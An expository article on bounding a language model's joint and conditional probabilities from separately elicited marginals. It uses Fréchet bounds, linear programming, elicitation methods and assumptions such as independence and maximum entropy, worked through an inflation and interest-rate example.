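# Recovering a language model's joint and conditional beliefs from separately elicited probabilities

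## What is being recovered, and from what?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people now routinely ask such models how likely something is. Suppose someone asks a model for the probability that inflation will fall next year (claim A), and it answers 0.7. In a second session, which holds no trace of the first, the same person asks for the probability that the central bank will cut its interest rate next year (claim B), and the model answers 0.6. These two numbers don't determine the probability the model would give to A and B both happening (a joint belief), or the probability it would give to B after learning that A had happened (a conditional belief). Recovering joint and conditional beliefs means working out such probabilities from the separate answers, or establishing how closely they can be worked out.

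Two claims, A and B, can each be true or false, which gives four possible combinations, called atoms. The table below has one cell for each atom, and x is the probability that A and B are both true.

| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | x | 0.7 − x | 0.7 |
| **A false** | 0.6 − x | x − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The model's two answers determine all the totals, but they don't determine x. If we knew x, we could find the other three cells by subtraction.

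A *marginal probability* is the probability of one event taken alone, such as P(A) = 0.7 or P(B) = 0.6. The name comes from its place in the margin of such a table. A *joint distribution* is the complete set of entries for the four cells, and the joint probability of A and B is x. The *conditional probability* of B given A, written P(B given A), is the probability of B if A is true. It is the share of the "A true" row that lies under "B true", which is x/0.7.

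No cell can be negative, so x must lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and every value in that range fits both of the model's answers. Statisticians call this range the *identified set* of x. The case where it contains exactly one value is called *point identification*. A logical relation between A and B is sometimes enough to narrow the set to one value. For example, if B were the claim that inflation will fall by at least one percentage point, B could not be true while A was false. The lower left cell would then be 0, x would be 0.6, and P(B given A) would be 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

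If the two answers are swapped, the model gives 0.6 to a fall of any size and 0.7 to a fall of at least a point. The lower left cell must still be 0, so x must be 0.7 and the cell "A true, B false" must be −0.1. Probabilities can't be negative, so no joint distribution has those margins. Reported probabilities are *coherent* when at least one joint distribution reproduces them exactly, so this pair is incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) takes the criterion from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who called a set of probabilities coherent if it can be extended to a probability measure over all logical combinations of the events. When two claims are logically unrelated, such as falling inflation and a rate cut, any two probabilities between 0 and 1 are coherent.

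### What depends on the free cell

Two models can both answer 0.7 and 0.6 but have different values of x. If x is 0.42 for the first model, the probability of a rate cut is 0.6 whether or not inflation falls, so the two claims are independent for this model. If x is 0.55 for the second, the probability of a rate cut is 0.79 if inflation falls and 0.17 if it does not. Because the models' separate answers are identical, those answers alone can't show whether a model has learned a connection between inflation and interest rates.

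The same difficulty arises in research on honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie by comparing their assertions with beliefs elicited from them. This works for unconditional assertions. But if a model asserts that a rate cut is likely once inflation falls, the assertion must be compared with a conditional belief, which cannot be calculated from the marginal probabilities of a rate cut and of falling inflation alone.

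Conditional probability also differs from actual revision. P(B given A) follows from the model's current joint distribution, but experiments are needed to find out whether the model adopts that probability when told that inflation has fallen. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) is one study of how models revise in practice.

### Counting the unknowns

The number of probabilities that the marginals leave undetermined grows quickly with the number of claims. A set of n logically independent claims has 2^n atoms, whose probabilities sum to 1, so 2^n − 1 of them are free. The marginals supply n constraints, which leaves 2^n − 1 − n numbers undetermined. That is 1 for two claims, 4 for three, 1,013 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. With ten claims, also asking for the joint probability of each of the 45 pairs would still leave 968 numbers undetermined.

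Logical relations between claims reduce the number of atoms. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about stock returns sorted into four ranges, exactly one of which occurs each day. Four logically unrelated claims would have sixteen atoms, but these have only four, so the probabilities of the ranges determine the whole joint distribution for a single day. Ranges on different days are not logically related, so four days give 4^4 = 256 atoms and 255 free numbers, of which the daily probabilities fix twelve.

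Andrews and Sarkar also write the problem in a matrix form that covers every case. The vector π lists the atoms' probabilities, and the vector p lists the reported probabilities. The matrix M has a row for each event and a column for each atom, with a 1 where the atom belongs to the event and a 0 elsewhere. In the inflation example, with the atoms in the order "both", "A only", "B only" and "neither", the row for A is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the row for B is (1, 0, 1, 0). The reports are coherent when Mπ = p has a solution whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The identified set of any other probability consists of the values it takes across all such solutions. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits this way of drawing inferences from partial commitments to the statistician Peter Walley, who called it the natural extension. The smallest and largest values in the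 identified set can be found by linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

### Three ways to elicit a probability

Researchers elicit probabilities from a language model in three main ways. The simplest is to ask for them, as Andrews and Sarkar do when they instruct the model to return a number between 0 and 1 to four decimal places. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that a model samples its text at random from a probability distribution, so any number it states is one of several it could have stated. How much this matters varies. When Andrews and Sarkar put the same questions five times to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of them.

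A second channel bypasses the lottery. Before a model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can ask "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and read off the probabilities of the possible replies. Since "Yes", "yes" and "sure" all affirm the claim, and some probability leaks to irrelevant words, the natural estimate is a ratio:

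P(claim) = (total probability of affirming tokens) / (total probability of affirming and denying tokens)

Keeling and Street doubt even this version. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70 percent and "probably" 12 percent, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of confidence, and rewording the question can change both. Where a company hides the token probabilities, repeated sampling can approximate them. For example, 95 affirmative replies in 100 trials suggest a probability of about 0.95, provided the sampling settings do not distort the probabilities.

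The third channel is a *probe*, a small separate classifier. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how it works. The researcher runs a sentence through the model and copies out some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). From those activations alone, the probe classifies whether the model represents the sentence as true. Many probes return a degree of confidence instead of a yes-or-no answer.

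These three channels do not measure the same quantity. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that token probabilities do not explain the confidence a model states. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to predict its stated confidence and a second, "calibrated" measure of confidence. The probes predicted both, and the two predictions were largely independent. A stated probability of 0.7 for A and a token probability of 0.6 for B therefore should not be treated as marginals of the same joint distribution.

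### Why the questions go into separate sessions

A model's earlier answers in a conversation affect its later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open models with pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and recorded how the second answer changed. The probability of "Yes" moved by 0.06 to 0.22 on average in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in the other, which was very small. Inserting the answers allows a clean comparison, but a model might react differently to answers it produced itself. For ordinary conversations, *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) estimated that 44.7 percent of answers given in a full conversation differ materially from answers to the last message alone.

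Separate sessions remove this influence. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model, unlike a human respondent, starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. The 0.7 for A then cannot affect the 0.6 for B. Andrews and Sarkar also had a practical reason for using one question per session, which is that it mimics different users asking different things. When they put all fourteen questions about a stock into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's answers were almost perfectly consistent with one another. That is convenient for a user, but it doesn't show whether the answers would have been consistent if the model hadn't seen the questions together. Probes need the same precaution, because activations also depend on context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a direction in the activations that normally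 separates factual from non-factual answers reversed on questions about consciousness after a conversation on that subject.

Asking each question in a separate session has a drawback. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning differs from session to session. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So the 0.7 and the 0.6 may rest on different assumptions, such as a recession for the first and a boom for the second. Averaging over many sessions reduces the problem. Andrews adds that the role assigned to the model, such as "you are a forecaster", should stay the same across a batch of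 questions, since it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree.

### Text, report and belief

"The model's probability" can mean three different things, which are easily confused. The first is the model's distribution over text, meaning how likely it is to produce a given string of words after another string. The second is the reported probability of a claim, the number that an elicitation yields. The third is a belief, a state that an observer attributes to the model to explain its reports and other behaviour.

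Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, separate the first two using a biased coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. When a model completes the sentence "The coin landed on", the probability it gives "heads" will reflect how often people write that word, which may have little to do with this coin. Asked to predict the toss, a model that aims to be right as often as possible should put all its probability on "heads". It should produce 0.6 only when asked for the chance of heads. They conclude that explicit reports, not token probabilities, are the sound way to obtain the probabilities of events, although they concede that current models' reports are often poorly calibrated.

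Dragonevskiy shows that even a perfect predictor of text can give one claim two probabilities. For example, a body of text might have two equally prolific authors with recognisable styles, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. If a prompt's style indicates its author with strength ρ, the ideal predictor gives the claim probability (1 + ρ)/2 in the asserter's style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the denier's, or 0.7 and 0.3 when ρ = 0.4. Both probabilities correctly forecast what the text will assert, but a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

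The confusion gets worse with two claims. Suppose a researcher samples yes/no answers about A and B in separate sessions, with token probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 for "Yes". Both answers will be "Yes" in about 42 percent of the pairs (0.7 × 0.6) because the samples are independent, however strongly the model connects the claims. Asking both questions in one session does not yield x either. The share of "Yes, Yes" transcripts then depends on how the first answer affects the second, and that influence can be arbitrary. In one of Armstrong's models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 12 percent of question pairs when the prompt set up an opinion survey, and in 81 percent when it set up a helpful assistant.

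Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Keeling and Street define a *credence* as a degree of confidence in a proposition, understood as a real mental state, and judge it plausible but unproven that language models have them. Smolin and Wilder set that question aside and tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict a model's responses to sixteen different questions about the case, including requests for probabilities, decisions and bets. For the most capable models it could, and one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other responses. In weaker models the stated probability was a much poorer guide. So a strong model's stated probability for a single claim seems to be a fairly good guide to its belief, at least in the three areas they studied: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts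 of social-science experiments.

However, their hidden number concerns one uncertain event at a time, so it does not help determine x. For Herrmann and Levinstein to call something inside a model belief-like, a method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" must also work on the sentence that joins the two with "and".

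## How far do separate probabilities limit the joint and conditional ones?

The range from 0.3 to 0.6 in the inflation example follows from a general formula. Write a for P(A), b for P(B) and x for the probability that both are true. The four cells of the table are then:

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| **A true** | x | a − x |
| **A false** | b − x | 1 − a − b + x |

None of these can be negative. The top left cell requires x to be at least 0, and the bottom right cell requires it to be at least a + b − 1. The other two cells keep x from exceeding a or b. Together these conditions give the *Fréchet bounds*:

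max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

We can show that x can reach both ends of its range by representing all the possibilities as a line of length 1. With the model's answers of 0.7 and 0.6, let A cover the line from 0 to 0.7. If B covers it from 0 to 0.6, B lies inside A and the overlap is 0.6. If B covers it from 0.4 to 1 instead, the overlap runs from 0.4 to 0.7, which is 0.3. Both arrangements are joint distributions with the right marginals, and mixing them in different proportions gives every value in between. The bounds are therefore sharp, meaning that the two answers alone cannot narrow them. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation*, call the first arrangement the comonotone coupling and the second the countermonotone coupling. They show that the same problem of fitting a joint distribution to known marginals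 underlies Bell's inequality in quantum physics and the bounds statisticians place on treatment effects.

George Boole worked out a "minor" and a "major" limit for the probability of a conjunction in the chapter "Of Statistical Conditions" of *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854). Maurice Fréchet derived the inequalities explicitly in 1935. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, credit Boole with the matching bounds on the probability that at least one event occurs, and Fréchet with proving that those bounds are the best possible. For two claims, P(A or B) equals a + b − x, so it lies between 0.7 and 1 in the inflation example.

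The gap between the two Fréchet bounds equals the smallest of P(A), P(not A), P(B) and P(not B). In the example, that is P(not A), or 0.3. The gap is widest, at 0.5, when both marginals are 0.5, and it is small whenever either marginal is close to 0 or 1.

### What remains open about a conditional belief

Dividing the bounds by P(A) gives the bounds on the conditional probability:

max(0, (a + b − 1)/a) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ min(1, b/a)

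| P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.895 to 0.947 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |

In the first row, the conditional probability of a rate cut can be above or below the unconditional 0.6, so the two answers don't determine whether the model treats the other claim as evidence for a rate cut or against it. The same is true of any two logically unrelated claims whose probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. If the claims are independent, x = ab, which exceeds a + b − 1 by (1 − a)(1 − b) and is smaller than both a and b, so x can always be higher or lower than its value under independence.

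In the third row, the conditional probability is known to within about five percentage points, but only because the model already gives A a high probability, so supposing A changes little. Supposing that A is false would be more informative, but P(B given not A) can still be anything from 0 to 1 in that row.

The fourth row shows that separate probabilities can tightly limit the joint probability while leaving the conditional unrestricted. Suppose A is the claim that the head of the central bank will resign this year, and the model gives it 0.01. The joint probability of a resignation and a rate cut then can't exceed 0.01. Yet the probability of a cut given a resignation could be anything from 0 to 1, because all of A's probability could lie inside B or outside it. This happens whenever P(A) is no larger than the smaller of P(B) and P(not B). People often most want a forecaster to answer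 questions about unlikely suppositions like this one, and the marginals don't narrow the possible answers.

### More than two claims

For n claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the bounds become

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The probability that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the claims' separate probabilities of being false. The probability that all the claims are true is therefore at least 1 minus that sum. It equals this lower bound when no two claims are ever false together. If the sum is 1 or more, there may be no case in which all the claims are true, so the lower bound is 0.

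*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the rule that the lower bound on the joint probability of n claims is zero whenever their average probability is at most 1 − 1/n. If each claim has a probability of 0.9, the lower bound is 0.8 for two claims, 0.5 for five and 0 for ten, while the upper bound stays at 0.9. A model that is 90 percent sure of each of ten steps in an argument may therefore be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent sure of the whole argument. With twenty steps, the lower bound is above zero only if the average exceeds 0.95.

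Real joint probabilities can lie close to a Fréchet bound. Data from Bhardwaj and colleagues on chains of AI agents, where each event is one agent's success, provide an example. When one copy of a Mistral model handed work to another copy, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. The probability of a joint failure was therefore at least nine-tenths of the largest value the separate failure rates allowed.

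Separate probabilities also limit how likely it is that at least a given number of claims are true. Suppose three claims have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The expected number of true claims is their sum, 0.9, so the probability that at least two are true can't exceed 0.9/2 = 0.45. A joint distribution reaches this bound by giving probability 0.05 to only the first two claims being true, 0.15 to only the first and third, 0.25 to only the last two, and 0.55 to none. The lower bound is 0. Perhaps surprisingly, it can be more probable that at least two of the claims are true than that any particular one is. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) gives formulas for the bounds on "at least k out of n" and constructs distributions that reach them.

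### Boole's problem as a linear programme

So far the only inputs have been marginals. Boole asked more generally what the probabilities of some events imply about the probability of another. In 1965 Theodore Hailperin showed that one can answer this question with linear programming. The linear programme is the one from the previous section, with one equation in the atoms for each reported probability. Kaski and colleagues note that Hailperin's method works when the inputs and the target are any logical combinations of the events.

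Hooker (2019), in *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization*, bounds the probability of a claim C in an example with eight atoms. Claim A has probability 0.9, "if A then B" has 0.8, and "if B then C" has 0.4. Hooker reads "if A then B" as "not-A or B", which is false only when A is true and B is false, so that combination has probability 0.2. Likewise, "B true, C false" has probability 0.6, so C has probability at most 0.4. For the lower bound, A and B are both true with probability 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so B has probability at least 0.7. Subtracting the 0.6 for "B true, C false" leaves a probability of at least 0.1 that B and C are both true. The probability of C is therefore between 0.1 and 0.4, as the linear programme confirms.

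Reading "if A then B" as "not-A or B" matters when the inputs come from a language model, because the probability of "not-A or B" is not the conditional probability of B given A. In Hooker's example the two are close, at 0.8 and 0.78 (0.7/0.9). But when the resignation has probability 0.01, "no resignation, or a rate cut" has probability at least 0.99, even if a resignation would rule out a cut. A researcher who asks a model for the probability of an "if" sentence has to decide which of the two the answer is before entering it in the programme.

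Conditional probabilities can also serve as inputs. Reporting "P(B given A) = 0.8" means that P(A and B) − 0.8 × P(A) = 0, which is linear in the atoms. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an old textbook, works through an example in which three attributes A, B and C each occur in half of a population, 80 percent of the A's are B, and 75 percent of the A's are C. The problem is to find what share of the B's are C. The A's take up 0.5, of which B covers 0.4 and C covers 0.375, so B and C must overlap within A by at least 0.275, which is 55 percent of all the B's. The overlap is largest when all 0.375 of the C's within A are also B and the remaining 0.1 of the B's, outside A, are also C. That makes 0.475, or 95 percent of the B's. Without the two percentages, the share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. With them, B must make C more likely than its unconditional 50 percent,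 but the strength of the connection is still not determined.

Adding reports never widens the range, but how much it narrows varies. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe three events that each have probability 0.6, where every pair occurs together with probability 0.465. The probability of all three can still be anything from 0.330 to 0.465. In their data on a system of four agents, adding the four triple probabilities to all the single and pair probabilities raised the lower bound on joint success from 0.25 to 0.41 and shrank the range by 86 percent.

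### When the target is a ratio

Bounding a conditional probability takes more care than using one as an input, because it is a ratio of two sums of atoms. If the model has reported P(A) exactly, dividing the bounds on P(A and B) by P(A) gives correct bounds on P(B given A). The problem is harder when P(A) can also vary.

Suppose the model also assigns probability 0.8 to a third claim, C, that house prices will rise. The sharp range for P(C given A and B) is then 0.33 to 1. The minimum occurs when A and B have probability 0.3 together, the lowest possible, and C is false in 0.2 of that, which leaves 0.1/0.3. Dividing the lowest possible probability of all three claims, 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.1, by the highest possible probability of A and B, 0.6, gives a looser lower bound of 0.17. No joint distribution has both values, because if A and B have probability 0.6 together, all three claims have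 probability at least 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the conditional is at least 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

The search for that minimum becomes a linear programme again if we divide every atom's probability by the probability of the condition, here P(A and B), and treat the scaling factor s = 1/P(A and B) as one more unknown. The scaled probabilities must sum to 1 over the atoms inside the condition and to s over all atoms. For each event with a reported probability p, the scaled probabilities of its atoms must sum to p × s. These constraints are all linear, and the quantity to minimise is the sum of the scaled probabilities of the atoms in which A, B and C are all true. The method fails only where the condition might have probability zero, since the conditional probability is then undefined.

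*Probability bounds of logical expressions*, a guide to an R software package, shows how to bound one conditional probability from equations or inequalities about others. One of its examples shows that simpler conditional probabilities may not limit a more complex one at all. A hypothesis has probability 0.7 given one piece of evidence and 0.8 given another, but its probability given both can be anything from 0 to 1. This is because the cases in which both pieces of evidence occur might be a tiny part of the cases for each, and the hypothesis could be always true or always false there. The guide also solves the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens one of three doors to reveal a goat and the contestant may switch to another. Switching wins with probability 2/3 if the host picks at random when two doors are available. Without that premise, the probability can be anything from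 1/2 to 1.

### Too many atoms

Computers can solve a linear programme quickly relative to its size, but this one has an unknown for each atom, so its size is exponential in the number of claims (van der Gaag, 2013, *Computing Probability Intervals Under Independency Constraints*). A computer can easily handle ten logically independent claims, but thirty give more than a billion atoms.

This doesn't matter when only the marginals are available and the target is "all true" or "at least one true", because the formulas above give the answer directly. With richer inputs, probably no shortcut always works. Kaski and colleagues proved that finding the smallest or largest probability that at least one event occurs is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve many other problems quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for those. The problem is NP-hard even when the inputs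 are only the probabilities of single events and pairs and are known to be coherent. Researchers already knew that deciding whether such inputs are coherent is NP-hard.

Hooker recommends column generation, one of three ways to handle larger sets of claims. It relies on the fact that some optimal solution has no more non-zero atoms than there are equations. For twenty marginals, that means at most 21 atoms out of more than a million. The algorithm starts with a few atoms, solves the resulting small programme, looks for a missing atom that would improve the answer, adds it and repeats until no such atom exists. The bounds are exact, but the search for the next atom can be slow.

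Van der Gaag assumes that some claims are independent once others are given. The claims then fall into small overlapping groups, and it is enough to solve a programme for each group and make neighbouring groups agree where they overlap. If the groups stay small, the computation remains manageable, but the bounds depend on the assumed independences being correct. Finally, one can accept bounds that are valid but not sharp. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) is one of many papers that compute such bounds by replacing Hailperin's programme with smaller ones.

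### Marginals that are themselves ranges

An elicited probability is rarely exact. If a model rounds to one decimal place, an answer of 0.7 stands for anything between 0.65 and 0.75, and 0.6 for anything between 0.55 and 0.65. The programme therefore replaces each equation with two inequalities. For two claims, this is the same as applying the Fréchet formula to the lowest values for the lower bound and the highest values for the upper bound. The lower bound is 0.65 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.20, and the upper bound is the smaller of 0.75 and 0.65. Rounding thus widens the joint range from 0.3–0.6 to 0.20–0.65. The conditional range widens more, from 0.43–0.86 to 0.31–1. Its upper limit is 1 because both marginals could be 0.65 and the two claims could be true in exactly the same cases.

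Errors in the separate probabilities add up in the lower bound on the joint probability. If ten claims each have a probability of exactly 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is at least 0.5. If each claim's probability might be as low as 0.9, the lower bound drops to 0.

Allowing for rounding can also make reports that seem incoherent consistent. In the swapped example from the previous section, the model gave 0.6 to a fall in inflation of any size and 0.7 to a fall of at least a point, though the second can't be more likely than the first. With rounding, the first could be as high as 0.65 and the second as low as 0.65, so one value fits both. If no values within the ranges fit, the programme has no solution and the reports are incoherent even after rounding. A related programme then calculates how large a profit a bettor could guarantee against them.

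Repeated sampling gives a different kind of range, which reflects sampling error. Suppose a researcher estimates token probabilities by asking each question 100 times and gets "Yes" 70 times for A and 60 times for B. Bhardwaj and colleagues put an exact confidence interval around each observed frequency, dividing the permitted error among the intervals so that all of them hold at once with the chosen confidence. They then run the linear programme over every combination of values inside the intervals, without assuming anything about how the claims are connected. With 95 percent confidence overall, the intervals are about 0.59 to 0.80 for A and 0.48 to 0.71 for B, and the joint probability lies between 0.07 and 0.71.

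With 10,000 samples per question, the joint range would shrink to about 0.28–0.61. No number of samples could narrow it further than 0.3–0.6, because more samples reduce only the sampling error. They contain no information about how the two claims combine, so that uncertainty stays the same.

The same approach extends from yes/no claims to quantities such as next year's inflation rate. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, starts from upper and lower limits on each quantity's distribution and cuts each distribution into slices of known probability. Each combination of slices is a cell in a table, and a linear programme searches over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the cells that are consistent with the slices' known probabilities. This keeps uncertainty about each quantity separate from uncertainty about how the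 quantities depend on each other. In Iskandar's worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence produced narrower ranges of plausible outcomes.

### Missing probabilities are not zeros

Some companies' interfaces return probabilities for only a limited number of tokens. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, considers a question with four possible answers where the interface returns 0.55 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The other two answers split the remaining 0.20 in an unknown way, so the identified set contains every vector (0.55, 0.25, m, 0.20 − m) with m between 0 and 0.20. Entering zeros for the two missing answers would give a total of 0.80, and splitting the 0.20 evenly would be an assumption.

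For a yes/no question, the probability of the claim is the probability of the affirming tokens divided by the total for affirming and denying tokens, so missing tokens can change it. Suppose the interface returns 0.62 for "Yes" and 0.23 for "No", leaving 0.15 missing. If the missing tokens are all irrelevant, the probability of the claim is 0.62/0.85, or 0.73. If they all affirm the claim, it is 0.77, and if they all deny it, 0.62. The marginal therefore lies between 0.62 and 0.77. When the interface returns tokens in order of probability, no missing token can be more probable than the least probable one returned. This limits each missing token, but many improbable tokens can still add up.

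Treating missing tokens as zeros causes the largest errors when every token that denies A is missing. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.90, irrelevant tokens on the list have 0.04, and the remaining 0.06 is missing. The false zero gives P(A) = 1, which makes the Fréchet bounds coincide. If P(B) = 0.6, the joint probability and P(B given A) then both appear to be exactly 0.6. But if all the missing probability belongs to denying tokens, P(A) is 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94. Allowing for this, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.6, and P(B given A) from 0.57 to 0.64. The false zero also makes P(B given not A) undefined, when it could be anything from 0 to 1.

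## Which assumptions turn a range into a single estimate?

The model gave 0.7 for falling inflation (A) and 0.6 for a rate cut (B), so x, the probability of both, can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher who wants a single number has to add an assumption. Statisticians face the same problem in statistical matching, where they merge surveys that asked different people different questions. *Statistical Matching for Categorical Data* (D'Orazio, Di Zio and Scanu, 2006) notes that uncertainty remains unless one adopts strong, untestable assumptions.

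The table shows what the most common assumptions give in the inflation example.

| Assumption | P(A and B) | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, or maximum entropy | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uniform prior over the feasible joints (mean) | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Conditional independence given a recession (with extra answers, below) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| B implies A | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0 |

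Every row has marginals of exactly 0.7 and 0.6, so all the rows fit the two answers equally well. Any reason for preferring one row must come from something other than those answers.

### Independence

Under independence, x is 0.42, and the model's probability of a rate cut stays at 0.6 if we suppose that inflation falls. That is hard to believe of a model trained on years of financial news, in which central banks raise rates to fight inflation. Independence would be a reasonable assumption if B were the claim that a certain football club will win its league.

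People often assume independence only because they have no data on the connection. Developers of synthetic personas (invented people meant to resemble a real population) do this too. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) examines a set of Korean personas whose documentation says that some attributes were treated as independent, partly for lack of public data. An earlier audit of those attributes found that correct marginals did not guarantee correct combinations. *MatrAIx* (2026), which also generates personas, avoids drawing attributes independently because doing so can produce implausible people even when every marginal is correct. For example, it draws a persona's education given their age bracket.

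The potential error from assuming independence grows with the number of claims. For ten claims with probability 0.9 each, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.35 that all ten are true. If the claims are either all true or all false, depending on one underlying fact, the correct probability is 0.9.

### Maximum entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the atoms. For atoms with probabilities pᵢ, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that anyone with incomplete information should use the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what they know. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 2013) applies this principle to an example with marginals of 0.7 and 0.6 and gets a joint probability of 0.42, the same as under independence.

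This is no coincidence. The entropy of a joint distribution can be written as

H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − I(A; B)

The marginals determine H(A) and H(B), the entropies of the separate claims, so only the last term, the mutual information, can vary. *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019) describes mutual information as the divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The joint entropy is therefore highest when the joint distribution equals the product of the marginals, which means that A and B are independent.

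We can check this in the four-cell table. As x rises, the entropy changes at the rate

log [(0.7 − x)(0.6 − x) / (x(x − 0.3))]

This is zero when (0.7 − x)(0.6 − x) = x(x − 0.3), and the only solution is x = 0.42. The entropy there is 1.85 bits, compared with 1.57 at x = 0.3 and 1.30 at x = 0.6.

Maximum entropy therefore adds no support for the claim that the model treats inflation and interest rates as independent. Jaynes's principle is a rule for choosing a distribution when a researcher knows nothing about how the two are connected. But the researcher may not know how the model connects them even if the model has a lot of information about the connection.

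One defence of the maximum-entropy principle is Jaynes's concentration theorem. It shows that among all long sequences of observations with the given marginals, the great majority have joint frequencies close to the maximum-entropy ones. Pittarelli replies that the theorem counts sequences without showing how probable any of them is, and that it applies only to probabilities derived from frequencies. A model's degree of confidence in a single future event isn't obviously derived from frequencies.

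*Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) studies the opposite rule, which chooses the joint distribution with the lowest entropy for given marginals and so makes each variable as informative as possible about the other. In the inflation example, this rule gives x = 0.6.

Maximum entropy differs from independence once the inputs include more than marginals. If the researcher knows the joint probabilities of A and a third claim C, and of B and C, the maximum-entropy distribution makes A and B independent given C, as *Exploring the entropic region* (2025) explains.

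### Conditional independence given a third variable

Let C be the claim that there will be a recession next year. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.5, and says that in a recession both falling inflation and a rate cut would have probability 0.9. The original marginals then require probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B without a recession. If we assume that A and B are independent once it is settled whether there is a recession, then

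x = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.48

and P(B given A) is 0.69. The assumption allows falling inflation to be evidence for a rate cut, but only because it is evidence of a recession.

The three extra answers narrow the range for x even without the assumption of conditional independence. Applying the Fréchet bounds separately to the cases with and without a recession gives a range of 0.40 to 0.60, compared with the original 0.3 to 0.6. Assuming conditional independence then gives a single estimate of 0.48. A different third variable would usually give a different estimate, and an irrelevant one, such as a coin toss, would give 0.42 again.

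Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, show how large an error such a choice can produce. Their data are human frequencies from a 2019 survey of Americans, not any model's beliefs. After weighting, 52.1 percent of the 3,360 respondents they used had credit-card debt and 40.6 percent had a car loan. From those shares alone, the proportion with both could be anything from 0 to 40.6 percent.

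Wu and Xiao then assumed that card debt and car loans were independent both among people who owned investments outside a retirement account and among people who didn't. That gave an overlap of 21.2 percent, almost the same as the 21.1 percent from assuming independence across everyone. The same people had answered both questions, so Wu and Xiao could look up the true figure, which was 28.0 percent. The assumption had missed about a quarter of the people with both debts. It failed in both groups. In one, the odds of having a car loan were 2.7 times as high for people with card debt as for people without it, and in the other they were 3.7 times as high. Nobody could have discovered this from separate tables of investments against card debt and investments against car loans.

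### A uniform prior over the feasible joints

Another approach is to treat x as uncertain and give every value from 0.3 to 0.6 the same weight. The mean of x is then 0.45, and the mean of P(B given A) is 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. This distribution describes the researcher's uncertainty about the model, so the model's own x need not be near 0.45.

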